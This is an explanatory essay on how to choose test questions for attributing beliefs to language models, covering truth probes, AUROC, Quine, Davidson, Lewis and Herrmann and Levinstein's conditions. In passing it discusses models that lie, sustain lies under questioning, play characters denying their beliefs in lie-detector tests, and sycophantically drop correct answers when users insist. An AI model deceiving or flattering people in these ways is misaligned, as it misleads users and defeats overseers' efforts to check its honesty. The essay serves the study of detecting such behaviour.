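# Choosing test questions for attributing beliefs to language models

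## What it means to test a language model's beliefs

Belief attribution means saying that a system takes some claim to be true, based on its behaviour, its internal states or both. People do this with each other all the time, and researchers now try to do it more methodically with large language models, the text-predicting programs at the core of chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. One reason is to detect lying. A lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false, so telling a lying model from a mistaken one requires some view of what the model believes. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that claims about a model's beliefs are difficult to establish at best, and that for current models the evidence may not settle them at all.

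A single correct answer doesn't establish that a language model believes something. Almost any current model answers yes to "Is Paris in France?", and it may well believe that Paris is in France. But it would also answer yes if it had only learned that "Paris" and "France" often appear together in text, much as "little star" follows "Twinkle, twinkle" (an example from Murray Shanahan's *Talking about Large Language Models* (2024)). If the user had instead written "Paris is in France, isn't it?", a model trained to be agreeable would also say yes. Further questions can help distinguish these explanations. An agreeable model should change its answer when the user insists that Paris is in Germany, and a model that has learned only the word association should have trouble when a task needs the fact in an unfamiliar form, such as working out which currency to bring to the Louvre.

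### From text to the next word

A language model computes with numbers, so text has to be converted to numbers first. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, use the fragment "Mike Trout plays for the" as an example. Software splits the fragment into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers that represents the token and its position. The model then passes these lists through a stack of layers (60 in LLaMA 30b, the Meta model that Levinstein and Herrmann studied). Each layer recomputes every list from its previous values and the lists of the tokens before it. The numbers computed in these layers are the model's activations. The model uses the last list in the last layer to compute a probability for every token that could come next, and "Angels", the name of a baseball team, should get a high probability.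 A program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

The model's weights determine how it does this recomputing. They are billions of numbers that are set during training and normally stay fixed afterwards. Training starts with pretraining, in which the developer has the model predict the next token across an enormous body of text and adjusts the weights to make the actual next tokens more probable. The resulting base model continues text, which is not quite the same as answering questions. Shanahan notes that a question followed directly by its answer may be an unlikely sequence in ordinary text, whereas a script in which named speakers take turns is common. Early chatbots therefore placed the user's question inside a hidden script of that kind.

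Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. In one common method, people rate the model's responses, and further training makes the favoured kinds of response more probable. Shanahan gives the example of an invented politician, Boris Frump, whom half the public adores and half despises. A base model asked to complete "Boris Frump is a..." might produce a compliment or an obscenity with equal probability. After post-training on ratings from people who prefer neutrality, it produces something like "a well-known politician". The model need not have learned anything about Frump for its answer to change in this way. Shanahan says post-training can also improve factual accuracy. This makes beliefs harder to test, because the same procedure pushes answers towards both the truth and whatever raters like to read.

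### Probes and how to read their scores

Besides a model's answers, researchers can use its activations as evidence, but nobody can interpret thousands of raw numbers by eye. Researchers therefore train a probe, a small classifier that reads one property from the activations. To build a probe for truth, they collect statements, label each one true or false, run each through the model and record the activations at a chosen layer. They usually record them at the end of the statement, because the activations at each word can reflect only that word and the ones before it. In "The earth is round", only the activations at "round" can reflect the whole sentence. The probe receives only the activations, not the words, and returns a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the probe so that true statements get higher numbers than false ones, and it leaves the language model unchanged.

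Accuracy, one of the two scores researchers mostly report, is the share of statements that the probe classifies correctly. The probe gives each statement a number, and any number above a cut-off, often 0.5, counts as "true". Accuracy has to be interpreted in light of the mix of statements. Guessing scores about 0.5 if half the statements are true, but if nine in ten are true, a probe that labels every statement "true" scores 0.9 without distinguishing true statements from false ones.

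AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) doesn't use a cut-off. It is the chance that the probe gives a higher number to a randomly chosen true statement than to a randomly chosen false one. Suppose a probe gives two true statements 0.9 and 0.4, and two false ones 0.6 and 0.1. The true statement has the higher number in three of the four possible true-false pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Accuracy at a cut-off of 0.5 is only 0.5, because the probe misclassifies the true statement at 0.4 and the false one at 0.6. An AUROC of 1 is a perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. A value near 0 means that the probe separates true statements from false ones but gives the false ones higher numbers.

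Neither score measures belief. Both compare the probe's output with the tester's labels, and the labels record what is true.

### Truth, assertion, belief, credence and other people's beliefs

Much confusion in this area comes from failing to distinguish things that usually agree. In the university's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025), Stanford data scientist James Zou gives the example of the popular notion that humans use only 10% of their brains. A user might accept this notion while a model does not.

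| | In the example | Where a tester can look |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | The claim is false | The science |
| Assertion | The model outputs "That is a myth" | The transcript |
| Belief | The model takes the claim to be false | No direct reading; behaviour and activations are evidence |
| Credence | The model's degree of belief in the claim is, say, 0.02 | The same, with more precision needed |
| Belief about someone else's belief | The model takes the user to accept the claim | Its answers and actions concerning the user |

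A model's beliefs can be false. For example, a model whose training text stops at a certain date may give false answers about later events, and Smith and colleagues point out that a lie detector should not flag these answers.

Assertion and belief are harder to distinguish, because the prompt can change either one. Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini, in its opening instructions, that it was Qwen, a model from another developer. Gemini was then very hard to talk out of the claim without strong contrary evidence or prompts close to a jailbreak. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen had no such effect. They also gave Gemini prompts from MASK, a test set for honesty, including one that casts the model as a secret agent guarding documents beneath the White House. With these prompts, one line telling Gemini to stop roleplaying almost always brought back its real identity. Smith and colleagues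 read the Qwen case as a real change of belief and suspect that the MASK cases are closer to acting. That reading is plausible, but a model keeping up a lie could also stick to its claim under questioning, and they concede that questioning may fail to expose a sustained lie.

A credence is a degree of belief. In the standard example, given in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025), someone with a credence of 0.25 that it will rain today takes the chance of rain to be one in four. The probabilities that a language model produces at every step are probabilities of words, not credences in claims. A model might give "Yes" a low probability as the next token because "Certainly" or "Paris" is a likelier way to begin the reply, regardless of its credence in the claim.

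A probe's output is no safer as evidence of what a model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann compare the probe to a stock market forecaster whose only source is an uncle who is always wrong. The forecaster reverses every tip and does very well. The forecasts depend entirely on the uncle, but they are the opposite of what he thinks, and he still buys shares based on his own opinion. A probe can likewise extract accurate probabilities from activations that the model uses quite differently or does not use at all.

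Chalmers also distinguishes standing beliefs, which a person holds even when not thinking about them, from judgements that are active at the moment. For example, a person believes that Paris is the capital of France even when asleep. In a neural network, standing beliefs would be in the weights and active judgements in the activations. Strictly speaking, then, a probe that reads activations measures what the model is computing about the statement it is processing.

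The last row of the table has its own research literature, whose results are easy to mistake for results about the model's beliefs. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) introduced KaBLE (Knowledge and Belief Evaluation), a set of 13,000 questions in 13 tasks. One task has the form "I believe that p. Do I believe that p?" The correct answer is yes, whatever p is. Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025) gives figures from the later journal version, which covered 24 models. Models released from May 2024 onwards were on average 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a user's false belief than a user's true one. For a third person's beliefs ("Mary believes that..."), the drop in accuracy was only 1.6%.

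Much of that failure comes from misreading the task. Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, gave ten open-weight models the same task in 18 wordings. Accuracy was 28 percentage points higher on true claims than on false ones with "I believe" and 50 points higher with "I vaguely remember", but 14 points higher on false claims with "I seriously doubt". In about 43% of the written reasoning they sampled, the model checked whether the claim was true, although it had not been asked to. When it did this, it answered correctly on 25% of false claims, compared with 76% otherwise. Adding an instruction not to check facts raised accuracy on false claims from 48% to 81% for the four wordings that express positive belief.

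KaBLE tests whether a model keeps track of what the user has professed. A program that always replied "yes" would pass this task without having views about anything. A model can also fail it despite having firm and correct views about brains. If anything, such failures are weak evidence that the model treats the user's claim as false, since that is what keeps it from confirming that the user believes the claim.

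### Labels for truth and none for belief

Anyone can check that "Paris is in France" deserves the label *true*, but there is no such label for whether a model believes it. Asking the model does not settle the question. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that a model asked about its beliefs probably does not consult its own internal state, since it needs only to produce a reasonable reply of the kind that training favours. People's beliefs can also be judged from their conduct. Someone who keeps putting money into the stock market presumably expects it to rise, even if they say otherwise. In a plain conversation, a model produces little besides text, so the tester has little other conduct to go on.

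Probes have the same problem, because they learn to predict each statement's label, and many properties besides truth match the labels on any ordinary list of statements. Levinstein and Herrmann list several, including "true and commonly believed", "true or asserted in textbooks" and "accepted by the scientific community". A probe that tracked any of these would have scored well on the datasets they used. Even a probe that tracked truth perfectly would mislead the tester when the model believed a false claim. It would mark the claim as false, and the tester would wrongly conclude that the model didn't believe it.

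Researchers usually get around the lack of labels for a model's beliefs by asking about matters so plain that the model very probably believes the right answer. They then use the right answer as the label for the belief. This sensible assumption is related to what philosophers call the principle of charity, which is to start by taking the other party to be mostly right about plain matters. But the questions with the safest labels are also the least able to distinguish belief from common opinion, textbook statements and the user's expectations, because all of these agree with the truth on a claim like "Paris is in France".

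The choice of test questions matters especially when a method is later applied to a question with no answer key. *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Small Large Language Models* (2026) covers three families of models, which mostly deny being sentient. It uses classifiers meant to detect the models' underlying beliefs and concludes that the denials are sincere. No one can check that result against the facts about machine sentience, so its credibility depends on how well the classifiers track belief on questions where a check is possible.

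### Whether there is anything to test

Some philosophers doubt that language models have beliefs. Shanahan argues that the bare model only predicts sequences, and that knowing "Burundi" is likely to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" is not the same as knowing where Burundi is. He adds that nothing can have beliefs about our world unless it can revise them in the light of evidence from that world. Levinstein and Herrmann reply that the goal of training does not settle how the model meets it. An investor may care only about profit and still need beliefs about companies to make one, and tracking what is true could similarly be a good way to predict text. They leave it as an empirical question whether models do this. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), Shanahan explains that his original point was about the proper use of the word "belief", which we ordinarily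 apply to creatures that can walk over to a pot, see whether it is full and report back. On that view the word fits better as systems gain sight, tools and bodies. Levinstein and Herrmann's reply answers the argument from sequence prediction rather well, but it is weaker against the demand for contact with the world. A chatbot without tools fails that demand, though a system that opens files or examines images at least begins to meet it. More recent work tends to allow that models can have beliefs. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) finds no conclusive case against it, and *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) reports that highly capable models behave coherently enough for talk of belief to predict what they do.

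Researchers can test a language model's beliefs without first settling whether it has beliefs in the full sense. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers proposes the term "quasi-belief". A system has a quasi-belief that p if its behaviour allows an interpreter, using an appropriate scheme of interpretation, to treat it as believing that p. Some philosophers hold that belief is nothing more than this, but Chalmers only stipulates what the term means. Someone can then ask whether a coding assistant quasi-believes that a file is in a certain folder, and predict where it will look, while leaving open whether it believes anything in the full sense.

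The software engineer Ben Congdon objects that the term admits too much. In *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, Congdon (2025) writes that on this standard even ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that mostly turned users' remarks back into questions, could have a quasi-desire to know more about the person typing, and that the difference between ELIZA and a modern model does not feel like one of degree. He may be right, but the difference in degree still matters for testing. If a tester asked ELIZA about Paris in ten different ways, the answers would show almost no pattern to interpret. A current model's answers would show plenty, but several interpretations would fit them. Choosing among these requires an account of what makes a scheme of interpretation appropriate, and philosophers disagree about that.

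## What theories of belief attribution require of a test question

Philosophers first asked how to interpret the minds of people, and they took the hardest case they could think of, a speaker whose language no outsider understands. They disagree about how much error an interpreter should expect and what evidence the interpreter may use. Both disagreements affect which questions are worth asking a language model.

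### Quine's linguist and Davidson's interpreter

Quine (1960), in *Word and Object*, imagined a linguist translating the language of a people with no previous outside contact, without a dictionary, a bilingual speaker or a related language to help. He called this task radical translation. A rabbit runs past, someone says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "rabbit" as a guess. To check the guess, the linguist asks "Gavagai?" in various situations, with and without rabbits, and notes whether people assent. Quine thought the linguist has no better evidence than this, because people learn language from cues that others can observe too.

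This procedure suits only what Quine called observation sentences, such as "Gavagai". People assent to or dissent from these according to what is in front of them, and they all do so in much the same way. "Bachelor" doesn't qualify, because two people looking at the same man may disagree if one of them knows he is married. "Paris is in France" doesn't qualify either, because anyone who accepts it will accept it whatever is in view.

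Even an observation sentence can be interpreted in more than one way. Whenever a rabbit is in view, so are rabbit parts, and someone who meant "there are some rabbit parts" would assent on exactly the same occasions as someone who meant "there is a rabbit". Quine concluded that several incompatible translations can fit all the evidence. A tester using a probe faces a milder version of this problem when "true" and "stated in textbooks" match the same labels. The problem is milder because the tester can look for statements on which the two differ, whereas no scene contains a rabbit without rabbit parts.

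Donald Davidson turned Quine's problem into one about belief as well as meaning, and called it radical interpretation. His argument for charity goes roughly as follows:

1. The interpreter doesn't yet understand the language, so the evidence can't include detailed knowledge of what the speaker believes or intends. Davidson (1974), in *Belief and the Basis of Meaning*, makes this the starting point.
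2. The interpreter can find out which sentences the speaker holds true, and in what circumstances.
3. Holding a sentence true depends on two unknowns, what the sentence means and what the speaker believes. Someone who points at a full glass and utters a sentence may mean that it is full and be right, or mean that it is empty and be badly wrong.
4. The interpreter therefore can't work out the meanings first and the beliefs afterwards, or the other way round. Both have to come out of the same evidence together.
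5. The way in is to hold belief fixed. The interpreter assumes that the speaker is mostly right about plain matters and looks for meanings that make the speaker's sentences mostly true.
6. With most of the meanings in place, the interpreter can go back and identify particular mistakes.

Step 5 is the principle of charity. Davidson thought an interpreter had to apply it, because we couldn't make sense of a speaker as having beliefs at all unless the speaker had a large body of true beliefs.

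A language model writes in English, so the tester doesn't usually need to translate its sentences. But the two unknowns reappear when the tester looks at the model's activations for a statement, which depend both on what the model takes to be true and on how it encodes that. Researchers who use the right answers to plain questions as labels for a model's beliefs are taking Davidson's step 5. The labels let them work out the encoding, which they can then use to read beliefs they did not assume.

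### Lewis and the errors we would have made

In *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis (1974) imagines a man called Karl and asks how the physical facts about him determine what he believes, what he desires and what his words mean. Lewis lists six principles that connect the physical facts to the mental ones, including a principle of charity, but he doesn't offer them as a practical method.

Lewis describes a crude version of charity, on which Karl's beliefs should match our own as far as the other principles allow. He illustrates it with Davidson's aim of finding the speaker "consistent, a believer of truths, and a lover of the good". Lewis thinks it more charitable to allow for Karl's circumstances. We shouldn't credit him with beliefs of ours that he has had no reason to form, and we should attribute to him the errors that we would have made with his evidence and training. More exactly, there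 should be a single method *M* of learning from evidence such that

*M*(our evidence) ≈ our beliefs, and *M*(Karl's evidence) ≈ Karl's beliefs.

The word "approximately" is needed because Karl's training may also have changed how he learns. For instance, he may never have learned to be wary of hasty generalisation.

The two versions can score the same answer differently. Suppose a developer trains a model only on old self-help books that repeat, and never correct, the myth that humans use only 10% of their brains. The model answers that the claim is true, however the tester words the question. The crude rule counts against taking this answer at face value, because doing so attributes an error to the model. The tester should first look for another reading, perhaps that the model is only repeating a slogan. Lewis's rule favours the face-value reading, because a sensible reader of those books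 would have come to believe the myth. If the model had instead answered that the claim is false, a tester using the crude rule would record a true belief, while a tester following Lewis would want to know where the model got it from.

Real training text contains both the myth and many corrections of it. To apply Lewis's rule, the tester would have to know roughly what text the model was trained on and decide what a sensible reader would conclude from it.

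Lewis also thought that Davidson's method relied too heavily on what people say. Another of Lewis's principles requires Karl's beliefs and desires to give him good reasons for everything he does, including what he says. A third says that Karl's beliefs should normally show in what he is disposed to say, unless he has a special reason for deception or secrecy. A chatbot whose training rewards agreeable replies may well have an ongoing reason of this kind, so its behavior on tasks is a useful check on its answers.

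Lewis (1983), *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, adds that we should interpret Karl, the person whose beliefs are in question, as a member of a kind. His example is a pocket calculator, the Texas Instruments 58C, in which a certain hardware state amounts to storing 6099241494 in register 17. In a defective 58C, the state still amounts to storing that number even if it no longer plays its usual role, because it plays that role in 58Cs generally. By the same reasoning, a tester can decide what an activation pattern represents from its role over thousands of runs, even if the pattern fails to affect the answer in one of them. Lewis insists that such exceptions must be rare. The relevant kind is less clear for a language model. It could be every run of the same weights, or only those in which the model has the same instructions and plays the same character.

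Lewis lets the interpreter use any physical fact, whereas Davidson allows only behaviour. Chalmers describes a version of the interpreter's task for AI, which he calls propositional interpretability. The interpreter works out a system's attitudes to propositions from its computations (its weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history) and relevant facts about its surroundings. The long-term goal is a "thought log" of these attitudes. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning and then a judgement, with credence 0.8, that a certain queen move will win. Lewis's task was imaginary because nobody has all the physical facts about his subject, Karl, but developers can attempt Chalmers's version because they have nearly all the computational facts about their own models.

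Chalmers points out that finding which concepts are active isn't enough, because *kill* and *humans* are active in both "kill humans" and "don't kill humans". A tester therefore needs some statements that share their main words but differ in truth. The attitude also matters, since a system can represent an earthquake as something that has happened, something to bring about, or a supposition to reason from.

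### What would count as evidence of a belief

How much internal facts should count depends on what a belief is. For example, a tester might want to know whether a travel assistant built on a language model believes that the last train home leaves at 22:10, the time given by a timetable in its input.

Representationalists think that believing something means having an internal representation of it that plays the right role, such as being available for reasoning and planning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), most contemporary philosophers of mind accept most of this view. Fred Dretske's version starts from states whose function is to track some condition. For example, certain marine bacteria contain tiny magnets that guide them towards deep water with little oxygen. Dretske doesn't attribute full beliefs to bacteria, because he thinks these require many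 such systems working together and some learning. To test the travel assistant, a representationalist could compare its activations for timetables that say 22:10 with those for timetables that say 23:10. If some internal state differs reliably between them, the tester can then alter that state and see whether the assistant's advice changes. The test questions need contrasting versions with known answers so that the tester can work out what the state represents.

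Dispositionalists think that whether someone has a belief depends on their pattern of actual and possible behaviour. The encyclopedia's example is Rudolfo, an alien who settles in the United States and becomes a tax lawyer and football fan. It seems natural to say that Rudolfo believes a field goal is worth three points, even if we know nothing about what is in his head. The relevant dispositions include agreeing with the claim, being surprised if it turns out false, drawing conclusions from it and relying on it in plans. A dispositionalist would therefore test the travel assistant in many situations, checking, for example, whether it says that a dinner ending at 22:30 leaves time for the train and what it does when a station notice gives another time.

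Two standard objections to dispositionalism also apply to testing models. The first is that the same belief leads to different behaviour in people with different desires. Someone who believes it will rain but likes getting wet, for example, may leave the umbrella at home. The second is that some beliefs hardly show in behaviour at all, as with a Muscovite in 1937 who thought Stalin's purges wrong but had good reason to keep quiet. Many later dispositionalists respond by including private dispositions, such as silently disapproving. A tester can't assume that a model has these, but can at least vary what the model has reason to say.

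Interpretationists also start from behaviour, and say that a system has whatever beliefs make the best sense of its behaviour. On Daniel Dennett's account, we attribute beliefs and desires to a system, assume that it acts rationally on them, and see how well we can predict what it does. Supposing that a woman believes a hurricane may be coming explains why she boards up the windows and stocks up on food. For the travel assistant, the tester might say that the user wants the cheapest way home from a dinner ending at 21:45, and predict that the assistant will book the train rather than a taxi.

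Predicting what a system will do from its beliefs also requires assumptions about its goals. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, stress that interpretationists attribute beliefs and goals together. A bare quiz question gives the model little to do except answer, and a wish to please would explain the answer about as well as a wish to be correct. Interpretationists also accept that two incompatible sets of beliefs and goals may sometimes fit a system's behavior equally well, in which case there is no further fact about what the system believes.

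Goldstein and Levinstein regard instability as potentially the most serious threat to attributing beliefs to language models, because a slight change of wording can produce quite different behaviour. One response they suggest is that each conversation creates a separate agent with its own beliefs, in which case a tester shouldn't pool answers from different conversations. Another is that the model has a stable aim, such as pleasing the user, and its words often differ from its beliefs. Inconsistent answers would then be evidence of lying, and the tester would need evidence besides the model's answers. Goldstein and Levinstein think representationalists have the easier job here because they can look inside the model.

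Functionalists define a belief by its typical causes and effects, and their view can be combined with any of the others. One typical cause is attending to something in plain view. Looking at a red shirt in good light, for example, produces the belief that it is red. This is a good reason to use observational questions, since the tester controls the cause. Chalmers reaches a similar point from theories of mental content. Theories that explain what a state represents by the information it carries seem to work well for perception but less well for abstract ideas like democracy, where the system's use of the state is more informative.

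### Herrmann and Levinstein's four conditions

Herrmann and Levinstein (2025), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, try to turn these ideas into requirements that a researcher could check. They look for an internal representation of truth, meaning some way the model tags a sentence as true or false and uses the tag to determine its output. They grant that many accounts of belief don't require such a representation, but they look inside the model because the usual behavioural methods suit language models badly.

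A researcher can pay people in a way that rewards honest forecasts. For example, a forecaster could announce a probability *x* of rain and receive 1 − (1 − *x*)² dollars if it rains and 1 − *x*² dollars if it doesn't. A forecaster whose credence is 0.7 can expect 79 cents from announcing 0.7, which is the most possible, but only 70 cents from announcing 1. A language model can't collect the money, and it is unclear that it would care about money if it could. Models also lack the shared evolution and culture that help people understand each other. But researchers can read every activation in a model, alter any of them, and start each test from the same state.

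Part of this argument is out of date. Herrmann and Levinstein say that language models don't plan over the long term, but Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) describe coding agents that break a goal into parts, write and test code, and revise their plans when something fails. There is now much more behaviour to interpret, but the argument from access to the model's internals is unaffected.

Each of the four conditions is a matter of degree. Accuracy requires that the beliefs we read from the representation be mostly true on questions where we expect the model to have true beliefs. If the readings are credences, they should score well under a scoring rule like the forecaster's. This matters because, if beliefs are worth attributing at all, true ones should help explain why the model performs so well.

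Herrmann and Levinstein consider requiring only that a model's beliefs be reasonable, which would be close to Lewis's rule. They admit that this may be more appealing philosophically, because a developer who controls the training text and prompts could trick a sensible model into terrible beliefs. They prefer accuracy because it is much easier to test, while it is hard to say which falsehoods a model ought to believe after training on most of the high-quality internet. They add that success comes from true beliefs, not merely reasonable ones. They think reasonableness may be the better standard for models trained on specially curated or synthetic text, which would include the self-help model.

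The accuracy condition severely restricts the choice of questions, because the tester must know the answer and have good grounds for expecting the model to know it too. An interpreter abroad likewise starts with chairs and rain rather than monetary policy. The condition rules out claims such as "humans have free will" and "Keynesian economics is broadly correct", along with much else that people would like to ask about. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest one use for a question that nobody can answer, such as whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even. A model shouldn't be confident either way, so a method that attributes a firm belief to it has probably made an error.

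Coherence has two parts. The beliefs should be roughly consistent, so that credences in a claim and its negation add up to 1 and a rewording with the same meaning gets the same credence. The method should also work on combinations of claims. If it can measure the model's belief that Paris is in France and the model's belief that Proust was French, it should also be able to measure the model's belief that both are true. Theories of rational belief generally require coherence, and a measurement that changes with the order of two clauses is a poor one. If the measured beliefs were badly incoherent, there would also be no single view of the world to attribute to the model.

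Testers can check coherence without an answer key. Nobody knows whether the number of stars is even, but a model's credences in "even" and "odd" should still add up to 1. But many things besides belief are coherent. For example, the sentences true in some imaginary world are consistent with each other, and a model could track them without believing any of them.

Uniformity requires the same decoding method to work across subjects. If a model represents truth along one direction in its activations for sentences about cities and along another for sentences about numbers, the representation is less uniform. If the representation is uniform, a tester who has checked the method on cities and numbers has some reason to trust it on a question with no known answer.

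The remaining condition, use, is that when the model works out what to output, it tends to rely on the representation in the way one relies on a belief. Researchers can test this by altering the representation so that a true statement registers as false, then checking whether the model's answers get worse. Use is harder to check for belief than for grammar. If researchers change the internal marking of "people" from plural to singular, the model should start to favour "is" over "are" as the next word. Changing a belief doesn't allow such a simple prediction, because the effect depends on what the model is trying to do. For example, true beliefs help both an honest adviser and a swindler, even though the two say different things.

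The philosopher Jacqueline Harding had earlier proposed three criteria for when a probe has found a representation of a linguistic property, such as being the subject of a sentence. The activations must carry information about the property, the model must use them in the right way for its task, and they must be able to misrepresent the property. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that the information criterion corresponds to their accuracy criterion, and that Harding's use criterion is close to their own. They consider the misrepresentation criterion redundant, because anything that represents truth could assign the wrong truth value. It is still useful when choosing questions, because a test set containing only statements the model gets right cannot show what the supposed representation does when the model is wrong.

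Herrmann and Levinstein deliberately set no condition on how beliefs should change over time. The standard view is that someone who learns *E* should adopt the credences they previously held conditional on *E*, but philosophers dispute this more than they dispute consistency at a single time. Researchers also had no developed methods for tracking a model's beliefs as they change. And those beliefs could change in two quite different ways, during training as the weights change, or within a conversation as the model reads new information. As a result, a model that gives up a correct answer merely because the user insists doesn't clearly violate any of the four conditions, and a tester who wants to count this as a failure has to add a requirement.

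### Whether the conditions pick out belief

One objection is that charity is circular, because the tester assumes that the model believes plain truths, trains a probe on them, and then concludes that the model believes them. The objection is right about the probe's score on its training statements, which can't count as evidence. But the assumption doesn't guarantee that the probe will work on statements left out of its training or on other subjects, or that altering the activations it reads will change the model's answers, so those results can count as evidence.

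McGinn, in *Radical interpretation and epistemology*, rejects charity altogether. He argues that if interpretation guaranteed that people were mostly right, traditional doubts about whether there is an external world couldn't arise, which he considers absurd. On his preferred method, the interpreter works out what the subject perceives before attributing beliefs. The nearest equivalent for a language model is to start from its input. If the timetable given to the travel assistant is out of date and the last train really leaves at 22:40, the tester should still expect the assistant to believe that it leaves at 22:10, since that is what its evidence supports. Observational questions remove much of the difficulty that led Herrmann and Levinstein to give up on reasonableness, because the tester knows what is in the prompt, even without knowing everything the model read in training.

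Uniformity faces a different objection, that it makes testing easier but has little to do with belief. A person can have beliefs about both cities and numbers even if the brain stores them differently. Herrmann and Levinstein largely concede this. They call uniformity a pragmatic requirement, and say that a model that tracked truth piecemeal would have beliefs in some sense, though no single representation of them. They also expect uniformity to become easier to achieve as methods improve, since a theory of where to look for each kind of belief would count as a uniform method. It therefore seems best to treat uniformity as a condition on the test. If a probe fails on a new subject, the tester can no longer rely on it there, but has learned little about whether the model has beliefs.

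Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, object that internal evidence can't identify a belief without a good deal of behavioural evidence. Their main example is Michael Bratman's distinction between believing a claim and accepting it. An engineer may design a bridge for twice the traffic she expects. She accepts the higher figure and bases the design on it, but she doesn't believe it. An acceptance can influence what a model outputs, occur across many subjects and be fairly coherent, so a representation of something the model accepts but doesn't believe could do well on the four conditions. Philosophers distinguish the two by how they change. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same across contexts, whereas acceptances vary with what is at stake. Friedman and Duede argue that current probes are too coarse to detect this difference.

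Herrmann and Levinstein can reply that their use condition already requires an effect on behaviour. But an effect on true-or-false answers, which researchers can measure most easily, would not distinguish the engineer's design figure from her real estimate. The objection therefore succeeds against tests that rely on such answers. It doesn't show that behaviour is enough, and Friedman and Duede don't claim that internal methods are worthless. Behaviour alone often can't distinguish a model that lacks a belief from one that is hiding it.

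Their distinction suggests how to extend a simple question. The tester can ask the travel assistant for the time of the last train when a user who misses it would have to pay for a taxi, and again when the user would miss a flight. The assistant may sensibly advise leaving for the station earlier in the second case. But if it believes the timetable, it should give 22:10 as the departure time in both cases, and it should change that answer when the tester adds a notice that the train has been rescheduled.

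## Which observational and common-sense questions make good starting points

In Herrmann and Levinstein's example, an interpreter facing an unknown language starts with whether there are any chairs in the room or whether it is raining, before moving on to monetary policy. Anyone in the room can see the chairs, so the interpreter knows the right answer and can be fairly sure that the speaker knows it too. This shared knowledge lets the interpreter connect the speaker's words to the world, even if the speaker is wrong about many other things.

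*Large Language Models and the Rationalist Empiricist Debate* (2024) stresses that children learn their first words in surroundings they share with other people, and that language models don't. Someone who types "Are there any chairs in the room?" into a chat window hasn't shown the model a room. The nearest equivalent is the model's input, which includes the conversation so far, the developer's instructions, any images and the results of any tools. One advantage of the input over a room is that the tester can know exactly what it contains, whereas an interpreter can't be sure that a speaker noticed the chair behind the door.

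Unlike rain outside a window, a pasted weather report contains the word "raining", so a model can answer by repeating it. If the report is wrong or a day old, the answer key should match the report rather than the actual weather, as with the travel assistant's out-of-date timetable.

### Four classes of question

Questions about the current input are the closest match to the chairs and the rain. A tester might paste in a shopping list and ask whether milk is on it, or let a coding assistant list a folder and ask whether a certain file is there. The model has just processed the list, so the answer is available to it, but it can also answer correctly by copying. A model that merely looks for the word "milk" will do well on ordinary lists but fail on one that ends "no milk, we have plenty". An image has no words to copy, but word association may be enough. Offices usually have chairs, so a model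 asked whether a photograph of an office shows any can guess "yes" without using the picture.

Common sense usually concerns ordinary physical and social regularities. A glass that falls on a stone floor will probably break, and people dry themselves after a shower. *Episodic Reasoning for Vision-Based Human Action Recognition* quotes the computer scientist Douglas Lenat and colleagues, who defined common sense as what an encyclopedia would assume its readers already know, such as that an object can't be in two places at once. Writers seldom state such things, so a model has to pick up many of them from text that takes them for granted. That makes a memorised reply less likely, but word association is still a plausible explanation for a correct answer, because "glass", "fell" and "broke" so often appear together. To check for this, the tester can keep the words but change the outcome by having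 the glass fall two centimetres on to a pillow.

Settled encyclopedic facts are those that reference works state, such as that Paris is in France or that water expands when it freezes. A model has probably seen them many times in training, which is equally good reason to expect it to know them and to suspect that its reply is memorised. A practical task can help, because a model that believes water expands when it freezes should warn someone who plans to put a full glass bottle in the freezer. That advice is common enough that the model may have memorised it too, so an unfamiliar task is better, such as deciding how much space to leave in a sealed water tank on an unheated boat.

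The last class of questions covers the model's own situation, such as which developer trained it or whether it can search the web in this conversation. This information could come from post-training, the developer's instructions or descriptions of the model's tools. Correct answers are weak evidence here, because developers train assistants to give stock replies about themselves. A model that had memorised "I can't browse the internet" would keep giving that answer after someone connected a search tool. The tester can connect and disconnect the tool, and compare the model's answers with whether it tries to search.

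The same question can fall into different classes depending on the input. "What is today's date?" is a question about the input if the developer's instructions include the date. If they don't, the model can only estimate the date from its training.

### Selection criteria

The tester must know the answer, because a mistake in the answer key makes a true belief look false. Besides free will and Keynesian economics, Herrmann and Levinstein therefore rule out predictions (such as that climate change will cause a global recession by 2050), open scientific questions (such as whether string theory is the right framework for quantum gravity) and even the claim that most people won't benefit from multivitamins. Answer keys also go out of date. *HalluLens* (2025), which introduces a set of tests for made-up answers, warns of wrong or outdated reference answers in TruthfulQA, a set of questions about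 popular misconceptions.

The model must also have had some way to learn the answer. Otherwise a wrong reply shows only ignorance, and a right one may be luck. Researchers can screen for this by asking the model. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) drew five responses to each question from the model in its ordinary assistant role and discarded questions on which it disagreed with the known answer. The paper uses "default belief" for the stance the assistant takes consistently when it has no incentive to lie. The screening suits the paper's purpose, which is to test whether a lie detector can still find that belief when the model plays a character who denies it. But the screening selects for correct answers, so the model's high accuracy on the remaining questions would not be a finding. It also discards every question the model consistently gets wrong, and a tester who wants to study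 false beliefs should keep those.

A question needs one clear reading, or a disagreement may be only about what the words mean. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026), a study of agreement in groups of models, uses 15 true statements, including "Bananas are botanically classified as berries." Without the word "botanically," a model that knew the botany might still answer "no" because it was using the everyday sense of "berry."

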